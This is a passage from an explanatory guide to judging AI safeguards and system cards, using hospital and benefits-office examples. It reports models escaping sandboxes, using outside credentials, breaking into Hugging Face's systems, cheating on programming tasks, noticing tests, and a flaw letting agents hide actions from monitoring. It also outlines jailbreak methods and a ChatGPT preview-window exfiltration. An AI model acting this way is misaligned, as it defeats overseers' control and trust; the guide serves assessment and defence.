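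With *β* equal to 1, an attacker needs about 14 sentences if *α* is one in a million and 28 if it is one in a trillion. Training that makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer therefore only doubles the length of the prompt. The result assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that the two writers are easy enough to tell apart. It doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour entirely, so that *α* is zero, or if the system limits the prompt's length or blocks such prompts. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone could find it easily.

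*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes three limits of filters. A capable model can follow instructions to encrypt its answer, and a filter without the key can't tell what the answer means. Users can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts and combine the answers themselves. Finally, no algorithm can determine what every possible program will do, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write.

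A filter that can't judge every case correctly can still block anything it can't interpret, including all coded text, though it will then refuse some legitimate work. Splitting a task is harder to prevent, because each part may be acceptable by itself. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating the problem as one of computer security, for example by restricting a system's inputs or outputs to forms approved in advance. That would ruin a public chatbot, but the benefits office could probably manage with a dozen standard replies.

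In a later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues consider a prompt filter that has less computing power than the model it protects. Most filters do, because they have to run with little computation. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, the filter can't distinguish this puzzle from one that contains a harmless request. The proof shows that no such filter can work for some models, but it doesn't show that every commercial model is one of them. It also doesn't rule out protections that use the model's own computation, such as the classifiers that read its internal signals.

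If these arguments are right, the operator of a public chatbot shouldn't claim that no jailbreak exists. The operator can still claim that skilled attackers won't find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, because none of the proofs shows how long the search takes. The proofs also don't affect the database that blocks changes to a bank account, because it does so without judging any text.

### How ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode was bypassed

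Restrictions outside the model can fail too, as OpenAI found with an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting turns off features such as agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. Fixed rules in ordinary software enforce these limits, so a malicious prompt can't get around them by manipulating the model. Willison welcomed the approach in June, but pointed out that the setting's existence implies ChatGPT without it doesn't robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

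OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was meant to stop data from leaving, but that malicious instructions in an uploaded file could still reach the model and affect its answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company's warning that data might still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

In November 2026, news outlets reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around the restrictions on ChatGPT's web page previews. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page whose code appears in a conversation. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the preview ran in an isolated area that could not read ChatGPT's stored data and needed the user's approval to contact outside sites. ChatGPT also blocked direct attempts to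 open new windows, but the area's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and a page nested inside the preview could open one without those restrictions. The researchers used this to access a user's entire chat history. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

This could work without the model breaking any of its own rules. Lockdown Mode had blocked the routes out that its designers had listed, but the preview window was one they hadn't listed. Check Point Research had found a similar oversight in March. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code.

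The benefits office's agent may have exits like this too. Suppose a caseworker's screen automatically loads images from web addresses in the agent's summaries. A malicious letter could then make the agent put a claimant's details into one of those addresses, and loading the image would send the details out of the office even though the agent can't send email. To look for such exits, the office can put invented claimants in a test copy of the whole system, have testers try to extract their details, and watch all outgoing traffic for the invented names. It should repeat the test whenever the software around the model changes, even if the model stays the same.

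## Reading what the developer publishes

The hospital and the benefits office can test their own systems, but few buyers can spend months attacking the underlying model or find out how its developer built the filters. For that they depend largely on the developer's system card. The developer has an obvious interest in a good result, but the cards also contain bad ones, such as AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor can judge how much each result is worth by asking seven questions about it:

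1. Did the developer test the version it released?
2. Were the production safeguards on?
3. Who attacked the system, and what could they see?
4. What counted as a failure?
5. How many trials were there?
6. What did the developer fix afterwards?
7. Did anyone test the fix, preferably with new attacks?

### GPT-5.6 in July and August

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with a system card on 9 July 2026. On 6 August it put new versions of two of the models, Sol and the smaller Luna, into ChatGPT under the same names, but kept the July versions in its programming tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product. A buyer who is offered "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to ask which version it is. OpenAI also added a prompt injection test to the July card on 3 August, so an assessor should save a dated copy.

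The August versions have their own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Its hacking results come from near-final copies of the models. OpenAI says that between making those copies and releasing the models, it did no new training designed to improve hacking. That is a good reason to expect similar results from the released models, but it doesn't replace testing them. The company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use ChatGPT, so a hospital that chose a higher setting would have no safety figures for it.

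The jailbreak test in both cards ran without the production safeguards. OpenAI explains that the test measures only the model's own resistance, and that the product's filters make jailbreaks much more difficult. The results therefore probably understate ChatGPT's resistance to jailbreaks, but they are relevant to what happens when a filter misses something.

Some of the filters read the model's internal signals, which differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes those filters separately for each model. The August card says the new models have the safeguards developed for the earlier ones, and refers readers to the July card for how well the monitoring works. A buyer should ask whether OpenAI retuned the filters for the August models and measured their performance again.

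The attacks in the jailbreak test came from OpenAI's own red teaming, and they adapt and escalate over a conversation. An answer counts as a failure if it meaningfully helps someone do harm. OpenAI reports the worst-case success rate of the defence, and expects that rate to vary more when the attacker has a larger budget. It doesn't say how many scenarios the test includes, calls the results "directional rather than definitive", and is still changing the test. An assessor can fairly conclude that Sol resists these attacks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, but shouldn't use the score as a failure rate.

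The number of trials also matters when judging small differences. In July, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression but doesn't say how many prompts it used. With 1,000 prompts per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, and with 10,000, about one time in a million.

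The August card reports prompt injection results only for the easier set of attacks, on which the new Sol again had a perfect score. OpenAI left out the harder set, aimed at web searches and other tools, which the July card had included. The benefits office would need the missing figure because its agent uses tools.

Besides AISI, four private red teaming organisations also attacked the July model. They had access from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't name the organisations, give the number of findings or say whether they tried again after the fixes, so readers have to rely on the company's statement for the last two questions on the list. The August card reports no new outside red teaming.

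The card summarises another outside result, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often on its programming tasks, and therefore didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI adds its own opinion that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model persistent. The card links to METR's full report, so readers can check the summary against it.

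### The same questions for Anthropic and Google

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards and is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports results from the final versions unless otherwise noted, and each section identifies which form Anthropic tested.

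That clearly answers the first question, but the card is less consistent about the second. Its summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", while the methods section says it has none. A vetted hospital laboratory that wanted Mythos would need to know which description applies to the tests and which to the product. On Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An organisation that builds its own product on the model would have to write and test its own instructions.

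Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also brought in external evaluators, who tested different versions of the model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. One evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity. As with OpenAI's four red teams, the developer both reports the outsider's finding and decides how serious it is.

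Anthropic states in its summary that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How much this shows depends on what counts as critical and how hard people looked. Less severe jailbreaks could still exist. The summary doesn't give the hours spent or the number of attempts, so an assessor should read the card's sections on internal and external robustness testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, makes the same statement about critical jailbreaks. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared. A reader who saw only that result would think worse of the product than the evidence justifies. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the model sound better than the card's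 results support. It calls the model "more resistant" to prompt injection than Opus 5, whereas the card says that it performed similarly or better in every reported test.

Google published several documents about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and a buyer could easily read the wrong one. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce the company's approach in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google also published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card says red team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That phrase answers none of the seven questions, because it leaves out what the thresholds were, who attacked the model and how often they succeeded.

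An assessor can look for answers in the long report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on how Google grades jailbreaks and on resistance to attack in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Its table of contents lists independent testing under the assessments of dangerous capabilities but not under resistance to jailbreaks, so the assessor should check whether outsiders attacked the safeguards or only measured what the model could do. Google also runs a trusted access programme, so the assessor needs to know which version of the product each result describes.

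A long report can still be unclear, though. thezvi complains that there was no way to tell what many of the scores in Google's report meant. He also says that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. An assessor can guard against this switching by choosing one earlier model and looking up its score on every measure.

Cards for new models may also rely on outside tests of a different version. In November Anthropic replaced Fable and Mythos 5.1 with version 5.2, again one model with two levels of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check whether the released model is too capable, but a jailbreak test on an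 early version could overstate or understate how well the released model resists attacks.

### Effort, results and assurances

Developers make three kinds of statements about robustness, and readers can easily confuse them because they often appear in the same paragraph.

Some published figures measure the effort spent on testing, and they are evidence about the system only when the developer also reports what the testers found. VentureBeat notes that the original GPT-5 card reported more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers. That is an average of about 12 hours each, which may be enough to find common weaknesses but is weak evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker who works for a month. OpenAI's 700,000 graphics-processor hours on GPT-5.6 also measure effort.

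Others are results with a denominator, the number of trials behind the rate. Irregular, a security company, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. OpenAI's card also breaks the result down by difficulty and states that the denominators differ slightly between models because some devices were unavailable. Readers can calculate the uncertainty from these counts.

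The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for scenarios like these could be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for an earlier model. But the benefits office has to consider a fraudster who can make 10,000 attempts.

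To interpret a failure rate, readers need to know how the trials were set up as well as how many there were. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, a difference of about four scenarios, which is too small to be meaningful. Mythos 5 was clearly worse, at 39%. But Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it, so 3.1% isn't an estimate of how often the model would escape in normal use.

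The model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether Sol noticed the tests less often or only mentioned them less.

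The remaining kind of claim is an assurance without a number. Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and published improvements over earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates for the different ways of using it, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. The filter may have become better at recognising harmless requests, or more lenient. Either could explain the drop, so a buyer needs attack results for both versions to tell which happened.

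In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that 9.9% of the new Sol's messages broke its rules in long simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI says it saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users, but it gives no figures for that trial. Real use is the better test because the simulation doesn't represent ordinary conversations, but self-harm is so rare in ordinary conversations that a small trial could easily miss a threefold increase. A hospital whose patients may write about suicide should ask how many conversations about self-harm the trial included.

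### What the law makes developers publish

Publishing a system card used to be voluntary. Anthropic says in its September card that it follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act will add further rules in 2027.

| Rules | In force | Developers covered | What they publish | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
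| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers; universities doing academic research are exempt | Their safety framework | 72 hours |
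| EU code of practice | The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement on 2 August 2026 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce those risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, SB 315. A buyer there should ask the supplier which of the law's duties apply and from what date.

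California's law lets a developer meet its reporting duty by including the required information in its system card. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, the law doesn't require a developer to publish an attack success rate or the number of attempts behind it.

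These rules were written for disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incidents developers must report are mostly harms on that scale, or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. If the hospital's assistant recommended a fatal dose to one patient, or a fraudster used the benefits office's agent to divert 100 payments, the developer would probably not have to report it. The EU code is broader and covers serious incidents in which a model leads to even one death, which developers must report within ten days.

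The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way. The full report on each model goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not to customers. The hospital and the benefits office should therefore require in their contracts that the supplier tell them about failures in uses like theirs, regardless of what it must legally report to the authorities.

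### Who should see the withheld detail

Developers have good reason to leave things out of their cards, because attackers read them too. OpenAI says the safeguards section of its July card is a public summary of an internal report that contains information potentially useful to attackers. It also withheld the scenarios it uses to prepare for new kinds of biological weapon. A working jailbreak or the exact wording of a filter's rules would save an attacker hours of work, and a developer can't take either back after publishing it.

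Developers sometimes cite the risk of helping attackers to justify withholding more than that risk warrants. An assessor mainly needs to know which version was tested, what access the testers had, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and whether anyone retested the repairs. Most of this is of little use to an attacker. Some of it could help, because a success rate for each subject shows where the safeguards are weakest. But OpenAI published such figures for its monitoring of biological and cyber requests, and evidently considered the risk acceptable.

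For the rest, critics reply that vetted outsiders can see the full version. OpenAI's own practice supports them, since it shared the biological scenarios with selected third parties. That work led to six new test tasks, on which OpenAI's safeguards flagged 93.5% of the red teamers' most important prompts. California's law similarly lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

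Vetted access has weaknesses too. The developer usually chooses the outsiders, who may be reluctant to criticise a company whose permission they need to test its next model. Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. An outsider's inspection gives buyers little assurance if they see only the developer's summary of it.

The hospital is unlikely to get the full report, and probably couldn't evaluate it. It can ask for a short statement, written by the outside tester, that says which version they tested, what they could see, how long they worked, how often they succeeded and whether the public card describes their findings fairly. METR's report on GPT-5.6 shows that outsiders can publish their own account without giving attackers instructions. If a supplier will provide neither the figures nor an outsider who has seen them, the buyer should give the supplier's assurances no weight.

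## Combining the evidence and deciding on deployment

The hospital now has evidence from a test on past messages, a measure of how well its staff catch bad drafts, a pilot and the supplier's system card. Its board still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the assistant. Engineers in other dangerous industries make such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

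### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at most two seriously harmful answers reach patients each year". The evidence consists of test results, records and documents, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. A defeater is a reason the claim might still be wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds warrants, which are statements of what each step of the argument depends on, and includes a trial safety case for a coding agent.

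It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for claiming that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and citing evidence with no argument in between. A supplier might similarly tell the hospital that its assistant is safe for patients because it scored 97% on a medical exam. The supplier would have to argue that patients' messages are like exam questions, and few clinicians would accept that argument once they saw it written down.

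### A short case for the hospital assistant

The hospital's main claim is that, on average, at most two seriously harmful answers a year reach patients. It depends on five smaller claims, here with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes at most one harmful draft in 100,000 | No harmful drafts in a random sample of 300,000 past messages | The grader missed some, or next year's messages will be different |
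| Staff stop at least 90% of harmful drafts | They caught all 29 that the hospital mixed into their queue | The 29 came from an earlier version, because the current one produced none, and its errors may be more convincing |
| A member of staff reads every draft | The software sends nothing without approval | Busy staff approve drafts unread |
| The version in use is the one the hospital tested | The contract requires notice of changes, and the software logs the version | The supplier changes a filter and doesn't count it as a change |
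| Nobody attacks the assistant | Only logged-in patients can write, and it opens no attachments | Relatives use patients' accounts, or patients paste in text from elsewhere |

The argument is mostly the arithmetic behind the hospital's limit. The assistant writes at most 20 harmful drafts a year, and staff stop 18 of them. The argument includes the last three claims because the arithmetic is valid only if they are true.

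The hospital can trace how each defeater affects the main claim. Suppose it finds that its grader catches only 80% of harmful drafts. The 300,000 clean trials then count as only 240,000, so the limit on the assistant's failure rate rises to one in 80,000, and the limit on harmful answers rises to 2.5 a year. The main claim no longer holds, and the hospital has to run more trials or find a better grader.

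Combining claims also lowers confidence. The first two claims each have 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of the two tests wrongly passes a system could be nearly 10%. To have 95% confidence in both claims together, the hospital would need about 369,000 clean trials and 36 planted drafts. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments and for people getting around safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave no margin.

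Even a sound case leaves some risk, and a named person or body has to accept it. Here, the board would have to accept harm to about two patients a year.

Some critics doubt that safety cases suit AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed them for mature technology, and that no case can rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so a well-written one may give a false sense of safety. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision managers have already made, but they still favour safety cases if developers build them up from the start of a project. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north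 star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The hospital can't fully meet the aircraft standard, because it buys a finished model and nobody knows how to calculate a language model's failure rate from its design. Its case therefore relies more on testing than an aircraft maker's would. Writing the case down lets a sceptic see which number to challenge, though it doesn't make the tests stronger. The hospital should pay a sceptic to challenge the case before the board votes.

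### From red teaming to an estimate of real attacks

The operator of the public chatbot has a harder case to make because it concerns attackers who may not have tried yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguing that the model can't give dangerous help (an inability case) from arguing that safeguards stop people from getting it (a control case). The operator can't make an inability case because its model is too good at hacking.

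Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The developer turns red teaming into an estimate of harm as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
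2. Red teamers try to get them answered with the safeguards on, and the developer plots each person's successes against the hours spent.
3. The developer adds time for every account ban a red teamer would have received, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get round a ban.
4. It combines the curves and extends them to estimate *E*(*r*), the extra time a novice would need to get *r* requests answered.
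5. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given time with an unprotected assistant, and how long novices are willing to keep trying.
6. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected assistant and with no assistant. The difference, called uplift, is what it compares with the threshold.

If a novice makes *Q* requests a week to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks, where *E*(*r*) is the time the safeguards add. The expected harm per year is *aD*∫*p*(*t*)*f*(*t*)d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the harm from each success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices persist. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because less of each novice's time goes into the attack itself.

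Suppose that 1,000 novices try to break into company networks each year, and that a fifth of those who persist long enough succeed. Without a chatbot, the work takes 60 weeks and 1% persist, so there are two break-ins a year. With an unprotected chatbot, the work takes ten weeks and half persist, so there are 100. With safeguards on the chatbot, the work takes 40 weeks and 2% persist, so there are four. The safeguards therefore cut the number of break-ins the chatbot adds from 98 a year to two.

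The 30-week figure would come from red teaming, but the 2% figure is a guess about how determined strangers are. If 10% would persist for 40 weeks, the chatbot would contribute 18 break-ins a year, nine times as many, even though the red team's results were the same.

Much of the published case rests on judgement of this sort. Clymer and colleagues cite "expert assessment" as the evidence that no other route to harm matters, that the set of requests is representative, and that the experts' own estimates are conservative. Experts also have to allow for illegal ways of evading bans, which the red team can't try. In their model, Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, though a helpful assistant might well tempt more people to try. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false,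 but say that a developer can make all of them conservative.

The case also depends on the developer continuing to red team after release and, if the forecast risk is heading above the threshold, strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, so a month was fast enough. But the simulation used example settings, and the evidence that the developer would act in time is its own written policy. A month would be far too slow for the benefits office, where a single letter can divert a payment. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious harm.

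They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. That is true as long as readers test it. An assessor should change the most doubtful input by a factor of about five and check whether the chatbot still passes.

### When safeguards fail together

Safety cases often rest on the claim that several safeguards together will stop nearly every attack. Suppose that refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.0125% of attacks (0.05³, or one in 8,000) get past all three. But if one attack in a hundred uses a disguise that defeats all three, at least 1% get through, 80 times as many, even though each safeguard still misses only 5%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same miss rate and the same weakness would cut the rate calculated under independence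 by a factor of 20, but the real rate would stay at about 1%.

To find out whether this is happening, the developer has to send the same attacks to all three safeguards and record each one's result, even when another has already blocked the attack. If the misses are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that two or more of 1,000 attacks will get past all three. If the safeguards share the weakness, about ten will. A real attacker who has found the disguise will get through far more often than ten times in 1,000.

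Safeguards are less likely to share a weakness if they work in different ways. A filter trained on the same examples as the model's refusals may well have the same gaps, whereas a database that blocks changes to bank details doesn't process the letter the model reads. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on such environments alone, and describes monitoring that now covers most uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

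Monitoring can fail too, and without anyone noticing. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A safety case that counted this monitoring as a layer of protection would have to record the unverified fixes as an open doubt.

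### What undermines a case, and how it shows

Some problems can undermine a whole case, and an assessor can look for signs of each:

- The supplier changes the model. Its name may stay the same, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in August, so the hospital should put a fixed set of questions to the assistant every week and check whether more answers have changed than repeat runs normally produce.
- The tests are unlike real use. Live messages then include many of a kind that the test lacked, or the real failure rate turns out well above the forecast.
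- Test items have leaked into the training data, or the system can look them up. It then does much better on the old items than on new ones of equal difficulty.
- The model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which can show up as a gap between its results in obvious tests and in realistic ones, and OpenAI recommends, according to The Indian Express, that developers track this recognition and set a level at which it blocks further progress.
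- The developer pays the assessors. The signs are mostly in the contract, which should say who chose them, who can edit or delay their report, and whether they gain if the product is released.

A developer can pay assessors without biasing them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays its red teamers large sums for getting past the safeguards and doesn't let them hold its shares, so they earn more by finding problems.

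It also matters who controls what assessors can publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models using some of its internal resources. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes one of them, Apollo Research, on the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may report that OpenAI declined to do so. These terms are fairly good, but thezvi objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Readers of Apollo's reports should look first for what Apollo says it could not assess.

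### How raters judged the companies' proof

In December 2025, independent raters found that no major developer had proved its safeguards sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

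One criterion required proof that safeguards against misuse meet the company's own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon shared the highest score, 25%, which means "partially addressed with limited information" on the raters' scale. The companies typically described how they would or might test their safeguards, without showing that the results would be good enough. Only OpenAI and the technology company G42 described having outsiders verify these safeguards, and both left it optional.

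No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This may be the more basic failing, because a company without a target can't prove that it has met one.

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' policies, so their scores don't measure how well the safeguards work. A company with strong safeguards and a vague policy would score badly. They also deliberately set a high standard, drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. They disclose a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

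After the policies were rated, Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI introduced safety cases. A buyer can still ask any supplier the raters' question, which is what target it set and what result met that target.

### Choosing the yardstick

The board also has to decide what to compare the assistant with. A standard of perfection would rule out every assistant, as well as the nurses who answer patients now. Rejecting the assistant may also harm patients if they wait longer for replies. It is reasonable to require perfection only where ordinary software can deliver it. The benefits office, for example, can require its database to refuse every attempt by the agent to change a bank account.

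Comparison with the existing process is fairer, but the hospital has to measure that process too. Its complaints file is a poor guide because it omits errors that nobody noticed. Human performance can be worse than people expect, as the Kenyan clinics' error rate without the AI tool showed. The hospital should therefore have the same clinicians judge both replies written with the assistant and replies written without it, and not tell them which are which. They should judge the final reply, since good advice from a model often does little for the people who receive it.

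An average can also hide worse results for some patients. If the assistant halves the number of harmful answers overall but doubles it for patients who write in Spanish, the hospital could have nurses keep answering those patients' messages. Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much, a principle that Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent". This principle might allow two wrong doses a year if faster replies prevented five missed emergencies. But the patients harmed by the wrong doses would be different from those helped by the faster replies, so the board should have to defend that trade-off openly.

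For attacks, comparing the agent's error rate with a clerk's can be badly misleading, because a fraudulent letter that deceives the agent once is more likely to work again than one that deceives a clerk. The benefits office should instead compare how much money it would lose in a year with each.

The remaining comparison is with the best alternative, which might be another supplier's product or a simpler design, such as a set of replies that clinicians have approved in advance. British safety regulation requires organisations to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that an organisation can stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that principle, two harmful answers a year wouldn't be acceptable if a cheap automatic check of doses could reduce them to one.

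Developers can misuse comparisons with their rivals. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let each company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic said it might require less of itself if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its addition to the risk would be small. If every company reasoned this way, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

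Comparing an assistant with the nurses shows the hospital whether an assistant is worth having, and comparing it with the alternatives shows which one to choose. The hospital should also keep its fixed limit, so that it doesn't accept a bad assistant just because the nurses performed poorly that year.

### The possible decisions

The board has more choices than yes and no:

| Decision | When it fits | Example | When to pull back |
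|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system misses a requirement and no restriction would make up for it | Five harmful drafts in 300,000, with staff catching half, would mean about 17 harmful answers a year | Already out of use, and a new version needs new tests |
| Narrow the use | Failures occur in cases that software or staff can pick out beforehand | Nurses alone answer messages about pregnancy | Excluded cases are getting through |
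| Add human review | People can catch the errors and have time to do so | Staff approve every draft | Staff catch fewer than 90% of planted drafts |
| Release in stages | The main doubts are about real use | The assistant drafts replies to 5% of messages | Harmful drafts exceed the number set for that stage |
| Release fully | The evidence, including the earlier stages, covers the whole use | The assistant drafts every reply, and staff still review them | Any of the above, or an untested change to the model |

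OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, where the new model had improved. OpenAI evidently didn't think the gain made up for the loss. It judged the model partly against the previous one, since a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of how well it does what people want. Comparing the two versions can reveal a decline but not a fault they share.

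A board can also approve further work without approving use. In the trial safety case for a coding agent, the decision was whether to fund the next part of the project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore argues only that a case could be made once the team had built the planned controls and the evidence had met its targets, not that the agent is safe to use now. A hospital with a promising assistant but too few test messages could likewise approve further work without approving use.

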